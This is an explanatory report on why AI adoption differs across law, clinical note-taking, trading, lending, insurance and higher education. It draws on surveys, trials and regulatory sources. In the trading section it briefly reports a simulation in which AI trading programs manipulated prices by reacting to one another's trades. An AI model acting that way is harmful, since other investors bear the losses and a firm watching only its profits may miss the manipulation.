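Confidentiality is another concern. Before lawyers put client information into an AI tool, Formal Opinion 512 requires them to assess whether anyone outside the firm could access it, according to the D.C. Bar. This favours firms that can pay for a secure system. Yet the duty has not kept Texas attorneys who use AI away from general-purpose products: 63% of them use ChatGPT, twice the share that uses the most popular tool made for lawyers.

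The same concern can also protect lawyers' income. A federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). A client who discusses a lawsuit with a chatbot instead of a lawyer may therefore lose the right to keep that discussion from the other side.

### Opening the market in Arizona and England

If restricted entry holds AI back, loosening the rules on who may own or run a law firm should speed up adoption. Arizona abolished its ban on outside ownership from January 2021. In February 2025 it licensed a law firm owned by KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms. KPMG could bring in capital and software that few partnerships can match. But an Arizona licence does not lift the bans in other states, so newcomers still can't easily build a national firm.

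Comparing prices and AI use in Arizona with those in similar states would be a good test. Lawyers' use of AI doesn't depend on outside ownership, because it doubled in Texas, which had made no comparable change when Arizona did. The reform is more likely to affect what clients pay.

England opened its market earlier and further. Outside investors have been able to own law firms there for more than a decade. Only certain kinds of work, such as conducting a lawsuit, require authorisation, so anyone may advise on a contract. Still, the first purely AI-based firm, Garfield.Law, received authorisation only in May 2025, evidently because open entry was not enough until the models could do the work.

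Garfield, an AI law firm, helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. A polite reminder costs £2, a formal letter before legal action £7.50 and the documents that start a claim £50, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm*. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) approved the firm under its existing rules after checking how it would control the risks. The system cannot propose case law, which rules out fabricated citations like those in *Mata v. Avianca*, and it takes a step only when the client approves. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

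Garfield's clients started more than 600 claims in just over a year, and the firm recovered or resolved more than £500,000, according to its own figures in Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. Garfield won its first trial, a dispute about £7,000 in unpaid fees. It prepared the witness statements and other papers, and a human barrister argued the case, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI law firm wins first court case after landmark trial*. The county courts receive well over a million claims a year, so Garfield's share is below 0.1%.

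Garfield is probably not taking much work from established firms either. Its founder says small businesses often left debts uncollected because pursuing them cost too much. A newcomer that serves people who had no lawyer before can grow for years without forcing anyone else to cut prices.

Kyra Law competes with established firms more directly. It advises mostly young companies, charges fixed fees and has no partnership structure. AI does much of the legal work and most of the administration, from signing up clients to sending invoices, and a qualified solicitor approves everything that leaves the firm. *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* (Rose, 2026) describes a client that had to raise £1.5 million by the end of the month. Other firms quoted £30,000 and eight weeks, while Kyra quoted £10,000 and could meet the deadline.

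Kyra took its first clients in April 2026. By November, according to its founders, it had more than 150 clients and annualised revenue of over £1 million. Its work is fairly routine. Kyra is also unregulated, so part of its price advantage could come from avoiding costs that regulated firms must pay, such as compulsory insurance.

More new firms are entering the market. SRA-approved Conclusive Legal began offering fixed-price litigation in November (Legal Futures, *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026). A European firm whose AI agents do most of the preparation plans to apply for an English licence next year (Hilborne, *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS*, 2026). An ABS, or alternative business structure, is a law firm that non-lawyers may own.

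### Corporate clients

Large companies can put pressure on established law firms without turning to a new kind of firm, by demanding lower fees or doing more of the work themselves. The managing partner of Norton Rose Fulbright told Bloomberg Law that most of the firm's clients expect its lawyers to use AI. Companies that support outside lawyers' use of AI most often give saving money and time as their reasons, according to Basu's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks*.

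It is less clear that companies are sending law firms less work. In a survey reported in Law360's *Texas Pulse*, nearly 60% of companies' chief lawyers expected to rely less on outside legal providers because of generative AI. But in Bloomberg Law's *Legal Teams Lean More on Outside Providers and AI, Survey Shows* (2026), 47% of respondents said they were using outside providers to handle additional work and risk, up from 32% a year earlier. The total amount of legal work may have grown, so that companies are doing more in-house and also sending more out.

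Companies' own lawyers also provide a rough test of the billing incentive. They have the same licences, duties and AI models as lawyers at firms, but they earn a salary and lose no fees when they finish early. In the Law360 survey, 56% of them used AI three or more times a week, compared with 47% at law firms. The gap is in the direction the fifth explanation predicts, but it is small, and some of it may be because in-house lawyers do different work. Hourly billing therefore seems to have only a modest effect on whether lawyers use AI.

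### AI-native firms in other fields

There is also little evidence outside law that AI-native firms are taking work from established ones. A 2026 study by Kim and Koning, which Chatterji and colleagues cite, found that AI-native startups were smaller than comparable firms, had fewer layers of management and employed a larger share of engineers. These findings don't show how many customers the startups have won.

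Chatterji and colleagues found that American public companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely than others to adopt OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. The data leave out private startups, and OpenAI designed the product for large organisations. Even so, established firms in general are not refusing to buy AI. Klarna and Alibaba automated their own customer support before any newcomer took that work from them.

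### Separating income from risk

The best test would compare fixed-fee and hourly matters of the same kind within one firm. The lawyers, software and penalties for mistakes would be the same, so risk could not explain a difference. If lawyers used AI much more on the fixed-fee matters, the likely reason would be the effect of billing on their income. If they avoided it equally on both, risk would be a more plausible explanation.

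Insurance premiums would also help show whether established firms were right to be cautious, because insurers lose money if they underestimate how often a firm makes mistakes. If AI-native firms charged a third of the usual price for years and paid no more for insurance than other firms doing similar work, established firms could hardly justify their slowness by the danger to clients. High premiums or frequent claims would suggest that their caution was reasonable.

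## Clinical note-taking, a fast exception in medicine

Many hospitals that make little use of AI for diagnosis have bought AI to write their doctors' notes. These programs, called AI scribes or ambient scribes, listen to a patient's visit and draft the clinical note. Scribes have spread faster than diagnostic tools, which suggests that the slow adoption of diagnostic AI is not due to something common to all of medicine, such as conservatism among doctors.

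Administrative work gave hospitals a reason to want AI note-taking tools. American clinicians work an average of 57 hours a week and spend seven of those on administration, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) from the US Government Accountability Office, which does research for Congress.

### From conversation to signed note

*Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* describes a 2024 pilot at the University of Chicago. Clinicians asked the patient for consent, then recorded the visit with an app on their own device. After the visit, they could correct the draft note and transfer it to the electronic health record. AI scribes typically use speech recognition to transcribe the visit and a language model to condense the transcript into a note.

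With most systems, clinicians must review the draft before it enters the permanent record, according to PYMNTS's *Ambient AI Redefines Clinical Productivity at Scale*. They then sign the note and are responsible for its contents. The table gives an example of what can go wrong at each step.

| Step | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Consent | The clinician forgets to ask |
| Recording and transcription | The program mishears a dose |
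| Draft | The model leaves out a symptom, or adds an examination that never took place |
| Correction and signature | A tired clinician signs without reading |
| Filing | Other doctors rely on the mistake |

### How fast scribes spread

In its March 2025 report *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems*, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates health technology, expected AI scribes to become "one of the fastest technology adoptions in healthcare history".

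Hospitals bought AI scribes quickly. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers the 2,784 American hospitals that use Epic's record system. By June 2025, 62.6% of them belonged to a health system that had installed a scribe or was installing one. That is more than a quarter of all American hospitals, even if no other hospitals had one.

Clinicians' own use has grown more slowly. In American Medical Association surveys cited by GAO, the share using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. That is still much higher than the share using it for treatment decisions. In the task survey by Bick and colleagues, only 5% of prescribers used AI for prescribing.

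Some health systems adopted AI scribes much faster than average. Vanderbilt University's medical centre gave one to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. By the end of March, clinicians were using it for 20.1% of visit notes (*Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, Vanderbilt University, 2026). *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned* (Bruce, 2026) reports that adoption at Stanford Health Care reached 48%, when executives had expected 30%. By contrast, AI eye tests reached 0.09% of diabetes patients in three years.

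Surveys of health systems give an even higher figure, but they tend to count any activity. All 43 systems surveyed by Duke Health researchers were doing something with AI notes, the most common use of AI in the survey, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*. Only 53% reported a high level of success with AI for documentation.

Hospitals outside the United States have also built their own AI scribes. A large academic hospital in Singapore began testing an in-house scribe in December 2024. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a Canadian one whose code anyone can use. These are single projects, so they don't show how fast either country is adopting scribes.

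### Minutes saved

Two randomised trials published since late 2025 tested whether AI scribes save time. In the larger one, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use a scribe called Nabla, use Microsoft's DAX Copilot or write notes as usual. According to *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group over two months, with a margin of error from 2% to 17%. DAX made no clear difference.

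The AI scribe Nabla saved doctors only about 23 seconds per note. Time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group, according to HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits*. But doctors used Nabla in just 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was nearly 80 seconds for each.

The other trial gave a scribe called Abridge to 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, in three groups that started at different times in random order. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the scribe saved about 20 minutes of note-writing a day (margin of error 15 to 26 minutes) after a few extreme readings were excluded. The reduction in work outside working hours was no longer statistically significant once extreme readings were excluded there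 too. These clinicians had to be willing to use the tool, and they typically used it for 71% of their notes, which probably explains much of the difference from UCLA.

A larger study without random assignment also found greater time savings among clinicians who used a scribe more often. It compared more than 1,800 users at five American academic centres with 6,770 colleagues. Users spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation, a 10% reduction, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. Those who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved about three times as much time as other users, but only 32% used it that often.

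Most such studies rely on time stamps in the record system, which can miscount documentation time when a doctor leaves a note open during a phone call. In Singapore, observers timed nine experienced users directly during 169 consultations. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) reports that documentation took 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe and 5.3 without it. Visits did not get significantly shorter, but the doctors spent more of the visit looking at the patient.

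Kaiser Permanente's rollout shows how little time a scribe can save in total when doctors use it lightly. The health system gave a scribe to more than 7,000 doctors at 17 medical centres and estimated that it saved 15,700 hours, or about a minute per visit, according to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. That is a little over two hours per doctor, which implies that each used the scribe for about 135 visits on average. Many clinic doctors have that many visits in a few weeks.

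### Burnout and vendors' claims

Clinicians who use AI scribes feel better than the time saved would suggest. In Wisconsin, the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%, although average professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. At UCLA, exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a four-point scale with DAX and by 0.23 with Nabla, compared with the control group, though the margin of error for Nabla just included no effect.

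DAX therefore reduced exhaustion without saving measurable time. Listening to a patient without typing may be less tiring, even if correcting the draft takes as long as writing a note. Clinicians also knew whether they had the new tool, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reviews several kinds of medical AI and includes 13 studies of scribes. It rates the evidence on time saved by scribes as low in certainty and warns that two products dominate the research.

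Vendors and publicists tend to give higher figures than the studies do. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* puts the Wisconsin saving at 30 minutes a day, 50% more than the trial found. The vendor Suki claims that its users see 5% more patients and each bring in an extra $54,000 a year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Early evaluation of AI scribes finds decreased burnout but limited financial ROI*. In the study of five centres, users saw half a patient more per week, worth $167 a month, or about $2,000 a year.

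Tests outside real clinics also show larger effects. In simulated primary care visits, an AI scribe cut documentation time by 69.1%, according to *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*. In real clinics, clinicians are interrupted, see complicated patients and can choose not to use the tool.

### Mistakes and consent

Doctors at UCLA reported that both scribes made clinically significant mistakes "occasionally", the middle of a five-point scale. One mild adverse event occurred during the trial. In Wisconsin, a language model graded 7,966 notes and gave them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, which accounts for major omissions. These averages don't show how many notes contained a dangerous mistake, and the grading model may have missed the same things as the scribe.

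Omissions are probably harder to catch than inventions. A doctor who reads in the draft that a patient's knee was normal may remember that they didn't examine it. If the patient mentioned stopping a blood thinner and the draft leaves this out, nothing on the page will remind the doctor. GAO adds that some scribes don't keep the recording, so a hospital can't check the note against it.

Clinicians who sign the notes are responsible for such errors. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, warns that AI scribes could lead to medical errors and lawsuits. Lawyers, auditors and patients have begun to read the notes closely, according to Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*. The notes also tend to be longer when clinicians use scribes, according to a study summarised by Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation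 time but longer clinical notes*.

Some disputes concern the recording itself. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleging that it had recorded a visit without permission. The complaint, *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, also alleges that the note falsely stated that the patient had agreed. GAO warns that patients may not always know they are being recorded. In the Wisconsin trial, 99.92% of patients consented and only 22 declined, so hospitals could avoid most of these disputes by asking first, without giving up many recordings.

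### Fuller notes and higher bills

American insurers pay more for a complicated visit than for a simple one, and the note has to justify the higher price. A doctor who treats a patient's diabetes and also discusses their depression may write down only the diabetes. An AI scribe records both, which can move the visit into a higher-paying category. The difference is often only $10 to $40, according to Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, but large health systems bill for millions of visits.

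The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) compared 698 of its doctors who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not. Adopters billed for 5.8% more work, measured in the units Medicare uses to set fees, which UCSF estimates is worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. Visits rose by only 2.8%, so roughly half of the increase came from billing more per visit. Insurers did not reject a larger share of the adopters' claims. However, the doctors had chosen to adopt the scribe, and the data don't show whether they provided more care at each visit or just recorded more of it.

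Trilliant Health's own evidence is weaker. At six health systems with scribes, the share of returning patients' visits billed at the higher levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. But the analysis had no comparison group, scribes were not yet common for much of that period, and the billing rules changed in 2021.

Insurers and hospitals disagree about whether higher bills are a problem. A Blue Cross Blue Shield study attributes $942 million in extra costs through 2025 to AI-assisted billing codes, though that figure covers more than scribes (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*). In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association calls insurers' accusations unsubstantiated and says that patients are sicker. The two sides apparently disagree less in private, where investors, insurers and providers all accept that scribes raise billing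 levels, according to PHTI's director, Caroline Pearson (Advisory Board, 2026).

Higher bills may be accurate. When professional coders in Wisconsin checked 6,110 notes, the billed diagnoses matched the documentation better in notes written with the scribe, scoring an average of 6.87 out of 10 compared with 5.94. But even accurate bills raise the cost of care, and some insurers have responded by paying for visits at a lower level across the board, according to PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026). If that continues, hospitals may lose the extra income while still paying for the scribes.

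Extra income gives hospitals a reason to buy AI scribes besides relieving tired doctors, but it is unlikely to be the main reason everywhere. Among hospitals that use Epic, 70.2% of nonprofits had adopted a scribe, compared with 28.8% of for-profits, after adjustment for size and other differences. For-profit hospitals should care at least as much about revenue. A few large chains may account for the gap, since the study counted adoption by health system. Scribes can also save hospitals money directly. At Wisconsin, the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35 after the rollout, and costs fell by $4.4 million.

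### What note-taking has in common with diagnosis

The same clinicians use AI scribes and diagnostic AI in the same hospitals, with the same patients. Both handle confidential data, and the same insurers pay for the visit. Sector-wide factors such as conservative doctors, privacy law or slow purchasing departments therefore can't be the main reason diagnostic AI has spread more slowly. The main reason must be something that affects note-taking less, but the two uses differ in many ways, so this comparison alone doesn't identify it.

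| | Drafting notes | Diagnosis and treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | The clinician was in the room and can compare the draft with memory | The right answer may take weeks or further tests to emerge |
| Typical mistake | A misleading record, which sometimes leads to harm | A missed disease or the wrong drug |
| FDA clearance | Usually unnecessary | Often necessary |
| Gain for the clinician | Less typing on the same day | Often none, and possibly a greater malpractice risk |
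| Purchase | From the record vendor's marketplace, which listed 12 scribes in June 2025 | Often a separate product that the hospital has to connect |
| Effect on income | Possibly higher bills | Unreliable payment |

Language models are particularly good at summarising conversations, so the capability explanation could account for this case too. Under any of the five explanations, we would expect AI scribes to spread faster than diagnostic AI.

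Low risk and light regulation are especially hard to separate as explanations for the fast spread of AI note-taking. Thousands of clinicians write notes with language models that have no FDA authorisation, because the law generally doesn't treat note-taking software as a medical device. One reason for this exemption is that a person can correct the software's mistakes before they do harm. Because the rules are light partly as a result of the low risk, comparing note-taking with diagnosis can't show which of the two matters more to hospitals.

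An AI scribe that also suggested diagnoses would allow a better comparison, because the hospital, vendor, microphone and clinician would stay the same. If a regulator let hospitals switch on the suggestions without clearance and clinicians ignored them anyway, regulation could not be the main obstacle. If clinicians began to rely on them within months, regulation probably had been the main obstacle.

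## Trading, banking and insurance at different speeds

Large financial firms have few of the practical problems that hospitals face with new software. They already keep their records in digital form, can afford good systems, and are used to close supervision. So finance is among the leading sectors in general surveys of AI use, and its use kept growing quickly in 2025. Allen reports that the share of financial firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau's old question, rose by 127% in the year to September, compared with a median of 76% for five large industries.

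Within finance, however, AI use differs greatly from task to task. The table compares three lines of business.

| | Trading | Lending | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does now | Predicts prices, places orders, helps with research and code | Estimates the risk of default, helps staff with documents | Flags fraud, sorts claims, drafts text, helps set some prices |
| Who checks it | Risk managers and automatic limits | Experts independent of the developers | Claims staff, actuaries, doctors |
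| How soon an error shows | Within seconds for a single trade, after years for some strategies | After months or years, and perhaps never if the bank refused the loan | When a customer complains, or after years of claims |
| Who bears the loss | The firm or its investors, sometimes other traders | The bank for a bad loan, the applicant for a wrong refusal | The insurer for a wrong payment, the customer for a wrong refusal |
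| Main rules | Limits on orders, bans on manipulation | Model-risk guidance, duty to give reasons | Insurance law, bans on unfair discrimination |

Much of this AI is older machine learning, in which a program learns one task from past examples and usually produces a number, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. Banks and trading firms used it long before ChatGPT. In April 2024 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders that the bank had more than 400 uses of AI in production, in areas such as marketing, fraud and risk. Firms added language models and agents later, and treat them differently.

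### Many agents with little freedom

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, published their fourth survey of AI in the industry in October 2026 (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warn that the 2024 and 2026 surveys covered different firms and differed in scope.

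The kind of AI that firms use has changed more than the number of users. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026. Two years earlier, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), 17% of uses relied on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI.

The 105 firms that completed the full survey also described how much their agents may do. A firm could report more than one kind.

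| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. The most common agents helped with coding and office work. Some 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to within a year. For executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, at most 9% used agents or planned to within a year.

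Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* summarises a global survey in which four in five firms had deployed AI, again mainly for back-office work such as software engineering and data management. Newer financial technology companies were ahead of established firms in using it for customer support, which fits the business-model explanation. At large institutions, 76% of respondents found it hard to measure AI's value.

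### Why traders keep agents away from trades

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge fund companies Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites the *Financial Times*. This presumably refers to newer AI, since such firms have long let conventional programs place orders without a person approving each one. Their caution is better evidence about trading than the British 9%, because many firms in that survey do little trading. Yet by the cost rule from customer support, trading looks like the best place in finance for an agent, because the firm sees its profit or loss quickly and bears most of it, or passes it to investors who accepted the risk.

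One reason may be that it takes many trades to show whether a trader is any good, even when each trade gives a quick result. Suppose a program makes money on 51% of its trades, where luck would give 50%, and all gains and losses are the same size. The margin of error on a success rate measured over n trades is about 1/√n, so the firm needs about 10,000 trades to tell the program's results from luck. A firm can test a program that makes 10,000 trades a day in one day, but a fund that makes ten trades a day needs about four years, by which time the market may have changed.

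Firms usually shorten the wait for results by testing a program on past prices that it did not see in training. This works less well for a language model, whose training data may include what happened next. For example, a model asked to choose investments using news from March 2020 may have been trained on later articles reporting that share prices recovered.

Losses can also grow faster than people react, so fast feedback helps only if something can stop the program in time. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. No AI was involved, and the error was very easy to see. Regulators later fined Knight for breaking a rule that requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange.

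The trading firm also does not bear every loss. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI programs that never communicated still manipulated prices by responding to one another's trades. Programs that trade on similar signals could also make price swings larger. Other investors would bear the losses from both, and a firm watching only its own profits might mistake the manipulation for success.

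### One loan application

American banks estimate credit risk under model-risk guidance, which describes how to keep faulty calculations from causing bad decisions. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced the original 2011 version with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

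Suppose a bank has built a program that estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a loan. Under the guidance, experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get the program changed should look for faults in it. They examine its design and data, usually before the bank first uses it, and later compare its estimates with how many borrowers defaulted. If the program estimated an 8% risk for each of 500 borrowers, about 40 should default. If 70 do, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the bank should adjust or rebuild the program.

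An applicant now asks for the loan. The bank would earn $800 if the applicant repaid and lose $6,000 otherwise, so with a default risk of p it gains on average only if

800(1 − p) > 6,000p

This holds when p is below 11.8%. The program starts from the average risk of 8%, adds 5 points for debts that are high relative to the applicant's income and 4 for two recent late payments, and subtracts 2 for a long-held job. The result is 15%, so the bank refuses the applicant.

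A separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles the applicant to the specific main reasons for a denial. The bank has to name the high debts and the late payments, and can't just say that the score was too low. If the late payments belong to someone with a similar name, the applicant can have the record corrected and apply again.

Few other checks would catch such a mistake. When a bank lends to someone who can't repay, it finds out within months or years, but it never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid. Even if the 15% estimate is right, 85 of 100 such applicants would have repaid. A wrong refusal costs the bank $800 of profit, while the applicant may lose the chance to buy a car they need for work. The bank therefore has little financial incentive to look for wrong refusals. The applicant does have an incentive, and the bank's duty to give reasons helps them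 spot a mistake.

A language model makes that duty harder to meet because it can write a convincing letter about late payments even if something else in the application decided the outcome. The bank could test this by deleting the late payments and running the application again, but it would have to repeat the test for many applicants and combinations of facts. It is simpler to let the language model extract figures from payslips and leave the estimate to the older program.

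The revised guidance explicitly excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly, and it leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance therefore can't be keeping language models out of lending decisions, though a bank might wait to see what rules fill the gap. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. British banks and insurers told supervisors in late 2025 that they saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). That suggests they found existing rules tolerable, but firms rarely ask for more regulation.

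Firms check AI systems less strictly in practice than the guidance recommends. Nearly all the British firms in the full survey had an AI policy, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网. The American guidance recommends that banks validate a supplier's model even when they can't see its code.

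Loans to large companies could help show how much the duty to give reasons matters. American law requires less explanation for these loans than for consumer loans, but a default still takes months or years to appear and costs the bank far more. If banks nevertheless let language models judge large corporate loans first, the duty would be a likely cause of the delay in consumer lending.

### Fraud checks in the same bank

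A bank's fraud program can block a card payment in a fraction of a second, without human review. The same bank may hesitate to let newer AI refuse a loan, although it has the same customers, budget and supervisors for both tasks. The same model-risk guidance also covers older machine learning used for either task.

When a fraud-detection program blocks a genuine payment, the customer can often confirm it by phone and try again within a minute. Fraud that the program misses tends to appear on the next statement, and the bank usually refunds it. The program therefore gets frequent corrections, and few customers suffer lasting harm.

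The law also treats fraud detection and lending differently. The American duty to give reasons generally doesn't apply to a card payment refused at the till. The EU's AI Act lists judging a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. Lawmakers were stricter on lending, where mistakes last longer and harm customers more. The two tasks therefore differ in feedback, harm and rules. Comparing them rules out missing data and lack of money as the main reasons for caution in lending, but doesn't show which of these three differences matters most.

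### Insurers approve with AI more readily than they refuse

European insurers have taken up generative AI quickly, but often only as a trial. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two thirds used it, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. About 64% of the uses were internal, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports. Insurers named privacy and security, compliance with regulations, and a shortage of skilled staff as the main obstacles. Mitton and Smith (2026) report in *Generative AI EU Market Survey* that insurers had little interest in agents that work without human review.

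American figures cover more kinds of AI and include insurers that had not yet adopted it. State regulators surveyed car, home, life and health insurers and published the results between December 2022 and May 2025. According to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' *Artificial Intelligence*, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers, 58% of life insurers and 92% of health insurers used AI, planned to use it, or planned to explore it. The life and health surveys counted some ordinary statistical methods as AI, which the car and home surveys left out. Life insurers had the lowest share even with this broader definition. This fits the view that slow feedback delays adoption, since life insurers may wait decades to learn whether they priced a policy correctly.

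Home insurers in the 2023 survey used AI most for claims, at 54%, compared with 42% for fraud detection and 35% for setting rates, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC*.

The health survey gives the clearest sign that insurers distinguish between their own losses and their customers'. Many American health plans require prior authorisation, which means the insurer must agree to a treatment before the patient receives it. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) counts 52 insurers that reported AI for approving such requests in individual plans and only nine that reported it for denying them. For large employers' plans, the numbers were 45 and five. These counts probably include planned and experimental uses, because the survey puts the share in production at only 29% for prior authorisation, compared with 70% for fraud detection.

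If AI wrongly approves a treatment, the insurer pays for it, but a wrongful denial may leave the patient without care and the insurer facing a lawsuit. Insurers therefore seem to accept AI's mistakes more easily when they bear the cost themselves. Since January 2025, California has also limited AI's role in denials by requiring a doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision that care is medically unnecessary.

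The distinction is also less sharp than it looks from the counts. If AI approves 70 of 100 requests immediately and sends the other 30 to staff, it hasn't denied anyone, but it has determined who waits. A busy reviewer may also treat the lack of an automatic approval as a warning.

Health insurers were even more cautious in pricing. None had AI in production to calculate the factors that determine a customer's premium, although car and home insurers used machine learning for similar calculations. Federal law is an obvious explanation for individual and small-employer plans, since it lets insurers vary premiums only by age, location, tobacco use and family size, which leaves little for AI to improve. But these limits don't apply to large employers' plans, and insurers had no such AI in production there either.

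State regulators are still learning how insurers use AI. They say existing insurance law applies whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision, according to NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026). Twelve states have been testing a standard set of questions for examining insurers' AI systems. In November 2026 California also asked insurers how they use AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

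## Students who adopted AI before their schools

Banks and insurers decide which tasks their staff may give to AI. Schools and universities have less control, because students can use a chatbot at home without permission. Students and universities can use the same models on the same essays and exercises, so if students adopt AI years before their universities do, the models' limited capability can't explain the delay.

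Surveys of firms and workers miss this use, since studying isn't a job, so the Census Bureau's figure for education leaves students out.

### How fast students adopted AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury, a selective college in Vermont with about 2,800 undergraduates. They emailed every student between December 2024 and February 2025 and analysed 634 responses, weighted to match the college's mix of subjects. Fewer than 10% of students had used generative AI for academic work before spring 2023, but 82.5% were using it by autumn 2024.

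The dates are less certain than the final level because students had to remember when they started. Only 27% of students began the survey, and those who never use AI may have ignored it. However, the student newspaper got a similar figure, 85.2%, from 1,026 students in spring 2025. Many of those who used AI did so only occasionally. Of all students, 23.5% used it only a few times a semester, while 36.8% used it at least a few times a week.

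Among Middlebury students, adoption was 87.4% in the natural sciences and 53.8% in literature. Access and price were the same for everyone, so the gap probably reflects how useful students found AI for their subject, as the capability explanation predicts. Stricter teachers in literature could also explain some of the gap, since Middlebury leaves AI rules to departments and teachers.

National surveys show that Middlebury was not unusual. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports that 57% of American college students used AI for coursework at least weekly in October 2025. The respondents came from an opt-in online panel, so the figure may be somewhat high.

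The share of American teenagers who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork rose from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024 (The Star, *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds*, 2026). By autumn 2025, 54% had used a chatbot for schoolwork, though part of this increase is because the question now covered all chatbots. Only 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). Use by teenagers continued to rise in 2026, and *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) describes a gap in AI use between richer and poorer families.

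### How universities responded

British surveys can be used to compare students with their universities over the same period. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. The table also uses the two earlier rounds, including *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025).

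| Share of UK undergraduates who | 2024 survey | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for any purpose | 66% | 92% | 95% |
| Use generative AI for assessed work | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| Put AI text directly into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| Say their university provides AI tools | 9% | 23% | 38% |
| Say assessment has changed a lot because of AI | Different question | 56% | 65% |

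The figures for university tools are rough. Some students who named ChatGPT may have meant the free version, and others may not know what their university offers. At Middlebury, only 10% of students knew that the college gave them free access to Microsoft Copilot.

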